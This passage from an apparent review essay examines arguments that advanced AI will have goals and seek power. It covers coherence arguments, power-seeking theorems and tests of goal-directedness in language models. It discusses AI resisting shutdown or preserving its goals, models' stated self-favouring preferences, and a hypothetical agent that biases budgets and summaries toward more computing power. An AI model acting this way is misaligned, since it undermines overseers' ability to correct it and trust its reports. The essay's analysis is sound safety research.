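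The rule requires her to remember what she has turned down. It also makes her act from then on as though she preferred Sydney to ordinary London. Over many choices, a system that followed this rule might come to look more like one with complete preferences. But it need not have started with them, and the ranking it seemed to follow could depend on the order of the offers.

One reply to Thornley concerns systems that don't look ahead. Suppose the job seeker holds ordinary London and is offered Sydney, and anyone who accepts Sydney will then be offered London plus £1,000. If she looks only at the current offer, she may refuse Sydney and miss the better offer. A designer who knew about the later offer could prevent this by making her prefer Sydney to ordinary London. Someone choosing a system's preferences in advance may therefore have reason to fill the gaps in them.

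Thornley answers that this gives the system itself no reason to complete its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed. And a system that did look ahead could accept Sydney for the sake of the later offer without changing its preferences. His answer succeeds against the claim that any advanced system will complete its own preferences. The reply he is answering still matters for forecasting, because AI systems do have designers, and training may favour whatever preferences earn more reward.

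Incomplete preferences could also matter for safety. A system with no preference between finishing a task and being switched off would not have to use resources to prevent the switch-off, and lacking that preference would not necessarily let an opponent exploit it.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Bales (2023) also concludes that the coherence argument fails. According to Harris's summary, Bales rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do.

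The earlier examples show how each claim could be false. An AI might leave a rare inconsistency alone if finding and fixing it would take more resources than the AI would ever lose through it. The job seeker avoids sure losses without having a utility function. And an observer who knows only that a robot maximises some utility function can't predict whether it will twitch left or build a factory, because each behaviour maximises some utility function.

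### From having goals to seeking power

Even if a superintelligence had goals, it would threaten people only if it pursued those goals in dangerous ways. Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known attempts.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divide a universe into regions and give an agent a utility function that adds up the value of each. In their simplest example, every region contains bits that are either usable or spent. The agent can destroy a usable bit anywhere to gain one unit of energy, then use that unit to restore a spent bit elsewhere. Say the agent's favourite region has three spent bits, and the region where humans live has five usable ones. If the agent values each usable bit in its favourite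 region at 1 and each one in the human region at 0, it destroys three human bits to restore its own three. It does the same if it values a human bit at 0.5, because each transfer still gains 1 and loses only 0.5.

But if each human bit is worth 2, the agent leaves the human bits alone. It would also destroy bits in its favourite region to restore spent ones in the human region. The theorem therefore shows that an agent will take resources from a region when it gains more elsewhere than it loses there. Thorstad finds this neither surprising nor, by itself, threatening, since designers choose the weights in the model and could easily make the human region's weight high. In a real system, developers may not know how to make a network give human interests a high weight, but the theorem doesn't address that problem.

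Alexander Turner and colleagues instead count possible reward functions. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any one of three rooms, and can stay wherever it ends up. Assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states in every possible order gives 24 reward functions. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares enough about future rewards avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which states that keep more options open tend to be better under most ways of rearranging the rewards.

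Thorstad replies by replacing the switched-off state with what he calls Dreamland, a set of, say, 12 connected states. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can now end up in 15 places, and the best one is in Dreamland under 80% of the possible arrangements. If the counting argument is right, most agents will go there, and developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the 12 states are nearly the same and value them alike, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, and the argument no longer supports the prediction that it will resist being switched off.

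This is a convincing objection to treating the count as a forecast, but it does not show that real agents would accept being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to keep running because of its particular goal, and that reason does not depend on a count of possible rewards.

Thorstad also distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree has to show that they would lack such restraints, or that their restraints would be too weak.

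Thorstad reports a narrower positive result from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. If we assume little about how designers shape an agent's goals, the agent is more likely to favour keeping its options open, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. The list does not include gaining power, and taking control from humanity might even close off some options, since there would be fewer independent people to deal with. Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means being able to achieve one's aims without giving anything up, every agent would find it useful.

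### When a random agent chooses power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis. He defines power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. He then considers an agent that has randomly generated goals and maximises expected utility in a situation with a finite number of choices and at least three possible outcomes. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, leave every assignment of utilities possible, and almost never produce an agent that values every outcome equally.

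Suppose one door lets the agent choose between a red and a blue prize, while another lets it choose between red, blue and green. We can ignore ties between prizes. Green is its favourite a third of the time, and then it takes the second door. Otherwise both doors offer its favourite, so it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second door with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

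Tarsney proves the general result that a random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers every lottery available in another position and some extra ones. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He also proves a version in which the larger set need only contain, strictly inside its boundary, a copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabelled. In that version, the agent is only more likely than not to choose the larger set.

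Survival fits this definition of power with only a little idealisation, since a surviving agent can choose to act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can only do nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

The agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its current position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one would be worth 0.9, and a failed attempt to gain it would be worth 0. The agent will try if the chance of failure is below one third, because the expected utility of trying is then above 0.6.

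Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney's theorems let us predict much less about these. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose. In a four-outcome adaptation of his proof, suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Each outcome the agent likes is worth 1 to it, and the rest are worth 0. An agent that likes three outcomes will choose the first position and rule out the fourth, for an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second position and make that outcome more likely, for an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what kind of goals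 the agent tends to have.

This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have higher expected utility than absolute power, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The results are therefore most informative about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, as in the worst case. Tarsney thinks they may not be very informative about a world of many competing agents, where seeking power requires sacrifices and is dangerous.

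His theorems also don't settle whether the agent's power reduces anyone else's. If four friends order a pizza and each will go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict only if they want different things and won't give way.

Developers don't choose goals at random, and Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random ones. Training might give these systems goals that make them averse to power, or goals close enough to human values that their power would be harmless. He also assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, and doubts that money pumps show advanced AI must do so. The power theorems can't repair the argument that a superintelligence must have goals, because they assume an agent that already has them.

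The remaining argument is about systems that already care about outcomes. Such a system, or its developers, may have reason to remove its inconsistencies. The system may also want near-absolute power if it could get it and nothing in its goals counted against taking it. Whether an AI system cares about outcomes depends on how developers build and train it. A system that only translates documents or estimates probabilities could be extremely capable without violating any of these theorems.

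## What tests of present models show about goals

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems care about outcomes, and whether more capable systems care more. Researchers have begun testing language models, but they disagree about what to measure. The choice matters because a model can give very consistent answers about which outcomes are better and still do little to bring any of them about.

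### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on this idea. It compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. The more the second prediction improves on the first, the more goal-directed the system is by this measure. The paper calls it maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.

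Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A prediction based on random choice gives each direction 50%, while the best prediction based on wanting cheese gives 80% to the cheese's side. The score is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability:

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

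A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that ran at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.28, the same as one that went towards it 80% of the time, because chance explains both behaviours equally badly. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision adds evidence.

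In Shah's construction, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so this measure would be uninformative if the goal could be the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of something else, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Researchers have to choose something that the text affects, and they may choose the wrong thing. If they recorded only what happened to the cheese, they could easily miss that the mouse was looking for water.

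So far the measure has been tested only on small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a goal square beside a cliff while wind pushed it off course. The score fell as the agent's choices became more random. When the task was made easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal also fell, because success was now weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But a narrower goal, reaching only the nearest of those squares, predicted the agent's path better and kept a high score, even though the agent's behaviour was designed for the official goal.

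Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this ambiguity is very hard to remove. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. A second mouse adds more ambiguity. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it might have a poor sense of smell, or it might be bluffing to mislead its rival. Modelling what each mouse thinks the other will do quickly takes more computation than is feasible. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only describes how well a chosen model fits a system.

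The objection seems right about the exact content of a goal, which matters for safety. The system that kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone had behaved well while they were there. The objection is weaker against comparisons. If one mouse finds the cheese 95% of the time and another 55% in the same corridor, anyone guarding the cheese should worry more about the first, whatever it really wants. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this practical use of the measures, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

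### Ability and effort

A mouse may also miss the cheese because it can't smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}.$$

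A score of 1 means that the model fully uses the abilities it has, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Researchers tested how models pursue a goal in a text-based world containing three, four or five blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If the simulated towers average 18 cm, random towers 15 cm, and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

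Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the software randomly altered a fifth of its actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most fell short of 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the gap. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

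The length of the larger task does not fully explain this. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" also helped, but not enough to close the gap.

The results give only weak support to the idea that capability brings goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. But the two highest-scoring models were among the newest, and eight models are too few to establish a trend either way. The models ranked similarly across tasks, including one in which a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up, which suggests that the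 test measures something fairly stable.

The study by Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers tried them, but the models often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The omission matters because Soares's argument that success at long tasks requires wanting is mainly about systems with much more training in this kind of reasoning. A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that a language-model agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but that irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

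### Consistent answers about outcomes

Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in their instructions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

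They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If $x$ averages 1.5, $y$ averages 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

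Larger models fit this description better. One test looked for cycles like the fruit trader's among sets of three outcomes. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. They valued some states as means to others. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the scenarios unrealistic, for instance by saying that hard work made a promotion less likely.

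Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures where their strongest preferences were reversed, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their present goals. But the larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

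Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models with simple statistical tools called linear probes. The probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. Rajcic and Søgaard got the opposite result from a different experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than guessing. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that no common sign of it exists. However, they compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, whereas Mazeika and colleagues read the activity inside one model at a time, so the classifier's failure is only weak evidence against probes. A more serious limitation of probes is that finding a ranking inside a network doesn't show that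 the ranking influences what the network does.

Critics have questioned whether each model has a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave much the same rankings when the researchers changed the language, spelling, wording or option labels, or placed the questions among software records, but these changes are mostly superficial. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries, which counts against treating the ranking as a property of the model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that some inconsistencies remain even when the prompt and the order of the options are fixed, and that they form patterns that random variation around a single ranking does not explain. A model might, for example, compare some cities by safety and others by wealth.

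The format of the questions may also create some of the preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that when a model has to pick one of two options, its answers become very sensitive to framing. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. They sensibly averaged over both orders, so that such a model counts as indifferent, but the models never had the option of answering that they had no preference.

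The best criticism is that the preferences models state may not guide their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the questioning with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and confirms that the answers are consistent. Across 28 combinations of model and subject, a single ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of answers the researchers had held back. They then tested whether these preferences affected the models' behaviour, and report a gap between the two. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies how models choose between real-world tasks, cites other recent work that found only moderate consistency in models' actual choices.

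Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that connects models' preferences to their choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these choices were still only answers to questions. A system that had learned to predict what a thoughtful person would say could give consistent answers without trying to bring about the outcomes it named. Larger models' rankings also resembled one another more, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. If a preference is a tendency to act in ways that favour some outcomes, as Grace suggests, then a ranking that has no effect on action is hardly a preference.

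### Steady and erratic failures

A misaligned agent should fail in a consistent direction, because it keeps aiming at the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, check whether models' failures look like this. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the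 second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which one would not expect from a system with a settled wish to survive.

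Models take longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models became more coherent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones they stayed about the same or became less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks' ability to identify the right goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently.

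Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the worst case is less likely, though accidents can also be catastrophic.

It is easy to read too much into this conclusion, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. If a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 5 and 15, incoherence rises from 40% to 75% even though total error falls from 100 to 20. The larger model's answers are closer to correct on average and more consistent. The measure also covers only failures. A system that finished 95 out of 100 long projects and failed erratically at the other five would score very high for incoherence, yet Soares would rightly say that it was good at steering towards results.

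The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The researchers believe their tasks involved no serious mistake about what to reward, but they worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The worst case often starts from such a mistake. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how consistently models pursue a goal than about how often training gives them the wrong one.

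Variance may also be easier to reduce than the conclusion suggests. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that this is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try other actions. But it could draft several plans and compare them before deleting anything. Developers have good commercial reasons to make agents more reliable, which would also make an agent with a wrong goal pursue it more steadily.

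### Assigned goals and lasting goals

Everitt and colleagues measured how hard models work toward a goal during a task. A model could score a perfect 1 on their test and have no goal once the task ended. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that measures each block only once during the test may be following that training.

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have only assigned goals. A living thing has to keep repairing and feeding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it drives, such as thirst, that help it survive. A language model produces text for people, and its goals come from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to preserve itself, compete for resources or dominate anyone.

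This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct to appear just because a system is intelligent. It is a weaker reply to Omohundro, whose chess robot protects itself for the sake of its goal rather than from instinct. An assigned goal could lead a system to protect itself in the same way for as long as the task lasted. Heylighen answers that instrumental convergence fails because the real world has too many interacting variables for any computer to calculate a realistic utility function. But a chess program can't calculate every possible game either, and it still avoids losing its queen. An agent could work out with little calculation that being switched off would end its task.

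In tests, larger models gave answers that opposed having their preferences reversed. This finding comes closest to evidence of lasting goals, but it does not include any action the models took to prevent a change. Better evidence would come from following one system through unrelated assignments. Suppose a company asks a model to draft a budget, choose a supplier and summarise a report. The model might overstate the need for computing power in the budget, pick a supplier that sells more of it, and leave a cheaper alternative out of the summary. Each result alone might look like an ordinary mistake. If the same unrequested bias kept appearing, even when it worsened the model's results on its assigned tasks, a lasting goal would become a serious explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out a simpler one, such as training data full of advice to buy more computers.

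## Whether developers will build agents anyway

Even if a language model has no goals except those in its instructions, a company can put a goal there and let the model work towards it for days. Genewein and colleagues accept that superhuman capability doesn't strictly require an agent, and mention oracles, Bengio's proposal and "myopic" systems trained only for immediate rewards. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, both during training and when supervising the finished system.

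### Three reasons to expect agents

Carlsmith's version of this forecast is about agents with what he calls strategic awareness. These agents understand the world well enough to work out what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching them off. He gives three reasons to expect developers to build such agents. He counts all three as incentives, in the same sense that carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material, even if no customer wants a flammable table.

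Carlsmith gives the most weight to the first reason, that agents are useful. Someone who wants to launch a product or run an experiment often faces an unfamiliar situation with little room for trial and error. In such situations, it helps to model the world and choose actions by their likely results.

Carlsmith is cautious about this argument. People have often argued that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and he thinks their record is quite poor. Driving might seem to require a broad understanding of the situation, for example, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that complex real-world tasks "fundamentally require" autonomous optimisation under uncertainty. Carlsmith's weaker claim, that such abilities help, is easier to defend. It is also enough to forecast that developers will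 build agents, since companies will pay for an ability that is useful even if it isn't required.

A useful agent can be made up of several systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with four programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs aims to raise earnings, but together they form an agent that does. A person could do one of the four jobs as a check on the others. But as the programs get faster, that person will increasingly slow them down, and the company will be tempted to automate that job too.

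The second reason is that current techniques may produce agents even for tasks that don't need them. Companies lack training data for many valuable tasks, so it may be cheapest to train one system that plans and learns quickly, then adapt it to each task. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if developers run out of good text, they could train on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. A shortage of text would then give developers a reason to train models as agents.

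The third reason is that agency might appear as a by-product. As with Bengio's Predictor, a network trained only to predict might start to plan internally, in this case because planning improves its predictions. This reason partly depends on the first, since training is more likely to produce planning where planning is useful. Carlsmith says it would be a substantial comfort if agents had no special advantage for the tasks people want done.

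### What companies let agents do

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which calls for governments to restrict AI to tools, says that the major AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described that year's systems as tools that answered one prompt at a time and kept no objective between conversations. Genewein and colleagues list much longer jobs from 2026. In one, AI translated the 500,000 lines of the software project Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another, an OpenAI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

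Programming suits reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The model tries a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. A program can reward it when the tests pass, so no person has to grade each step.

Agents are also spreading among companies that buy AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were expanding their use of agents beyond pilot projects, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still more common than agents: 47% of all respondents said their organisations were expanding chatbots across the enterprise, and about 20% said the same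 of agents.

A company can use agents and still restrict what they do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency, which depends on what a system can do, from autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without a user. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unattended. One that can browse the web and edit files has more agency, but little autonomy if it must ask permission for every change. Developers can therefore sell the same model with different amounts of autonomy.

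Many companies seem to give AI agents little autonomy. The business research firm PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Most of the rest would limit them to reading company directories. Tata Consultancy Services, which sells IT services, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries and found that only 10% of their companies let agents carry out decisions without human approval, according to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives Like AI's Productivity Boost, but Few Trust It to Act* (2026).

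EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives a higher figure. Of the 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions. Some let agents start financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%). The gap between 10% and 41% probably comes partly from differences in the questions, because an organisation that lets an agent approve one kind of contract may still require human approval for everything else. McKinsey, EY and Tata all sell help with adopting AI, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the growth among large companies is easier to trust.

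### Small gains so far

If agents are useful, companies should eventually be able to measure the benefit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though more large companies were using agents.

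This is weak evidence against Carlsmith's first reason. Both surveys covered AI in general, and the executives who reported their own use to Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Their three-year period also includes a long stretch before companies had capable agents. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be noticeable but not transformative.

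Developers may build agents even while their customers see little profit from them. Aguirre writes that companies hope to win a share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing human labour. A chatbot helps an accountant work faster, whereas a reliable agent could be sold as a replacement for the accountant. Companies will invest heavily for the chance to sell such replacements, so the incentive would disappear only after years of disappointing results.

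### Successful systems that are not agents

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman in its field without being an agent. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence and gets back a predicted structure. AlphaFold doesn't decide which protein is worth studying or order a laboratory test. Carlsmith expects many such systems to exist alongside agents, and thinks they may help manage the risks from agents.

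Protein folding has a clearly stated question and an answer that scientists can check against measurements, but running a drug company has neither, because it includes deciding which disease to work on, what to do after a failed trial, and when to give up. AlphaFold also makes agents more useful, because an agent running a drug project can use it to predict a protein's structure whenever it needs one. So although AlphaFold is good evidence that some of the most valuable AI will not be agents, it is weak evidence that developers won't build agents as well.

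### How much agency would customers want?

People may want agents without wanting single-minded ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes maximising a utility function from weaker kinds of goal-directedness. She imagines a series of thermostats. The first switches on the heating, and a better one also controls the windows. Much further along, a system renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Only a system near the far end of the series would want control of everything that could affect the temperature.

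No physical system can maximise perfectly, because that would take too much computation, so Grace calls all real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents". Weak pseudo-agents make an outcome much more likely without searching for strange new ways to bring it about. Her example is a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. These rules could make it tidy a house reliably without leading it to think about improving itself.

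Grace argues that economic incentives also limit how much agency companies will give their systems. Customers want systems that can work out a strategy for a given objective, but if strong maximisers do damage whenever the objective is slightly wrong, customers will encounter minor damage long before any catastrophe. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Companies should therefore stop adding agency when the side effects cost them more than the extra results are worth. Grace admits that this is probably more agency than would be best for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

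EY's survey fits Grace's argument fairly well. Almost all the organisations (99%) reported a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year, though EY did not measure how serious these were. More than half named reliability or judgment among their three main barriers to using agents. But organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them were more willing to let agents make financial transactions without prior approval (54% versus 33%). EY notes that this is only a correlation. If better controls lead companies to delegate more, the stopping point Grace describes will move as controls improve.

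Her argument also counts more against the idea of a single-minded maximiser than against Carlsmith's forecast. Carlsmith does not assume that agents maximise expected utility, have long-term aims or always keep the same objectives. In the harmless future that Grace describes, one AI tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans strategy and forecasts the market, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because it wasn't designed to do that. This system could easily meet Carlsmith's definition of a strategically aware agent.

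A robot made of fixed rules may have no rule for what to do when its usual methods fail, such as when a major supplier goes bankrupt overnight. Walmart would pay more for a system that could find another supplier. This gives developers a reason to build flexible systems, but not, by itself, systems that will do anything that works, such as breaking into a competitor's computers. A company that might be sued would want a system that never considered doing that. I think Grace is right that customers will want limits, but wanting them doesn't ensure that developers can train limits that still hold in situations nobody anticipated.

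One reply to Grace is that even if the first advanced systems may be weak pseudo-agents, superintelligence will come from systems that redesign themselves. On this view, a system that kept removing its own inconsistencies would end up close to a maximiser. Grace had already questioned whether such fixes would make a system more consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to match pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is as inconsistent as before.

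According to the reply, such failures are temporary, because a clever system could quickly revise itself many times and would stop only when it found nothing left to fix. This seems plausible for a system that is free to rewrite itself by its own standards. But the reply concedes that if many pseudo-agents build one another's successors in a commercial economy, customers' demand for trust and reliability could push towards less agency. Grace's case is therefore stronger if progress is gradual.

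A second answer is that even if most systems were modest, one that was not could still endanger the world, especially if it had no serious rivals. Grace complains more generally that nobody has measured how strongly economic pressure pushes towards goal-directedness, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

### Choosing tools deliberately

If superintelligence had to have goals, the only safe options would be to get the goals right or not to build it. But if the goals come from people, people could choose not to supply them. Aguirre wants governments to make that choice. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is brilliant but only at one game. He would allow all of these, carefully manage systems with two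 of the properties, and stop developers from building those with all three at or above the level of the best humans.

Aguirre explains what he means by control in *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in *Keep The Future Human*. He thinks people should make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, he wants its developers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify that number. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Such proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, though Aguirre hopes AI will help extend them.

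He also suggests combining tools into larger systems that are general and highly capable, even though no single tool is. This could go wrong if the tools together form an agent, as four programs that are not agents do in Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive. The combination remains a tool only if a person makes a real decision at some step.

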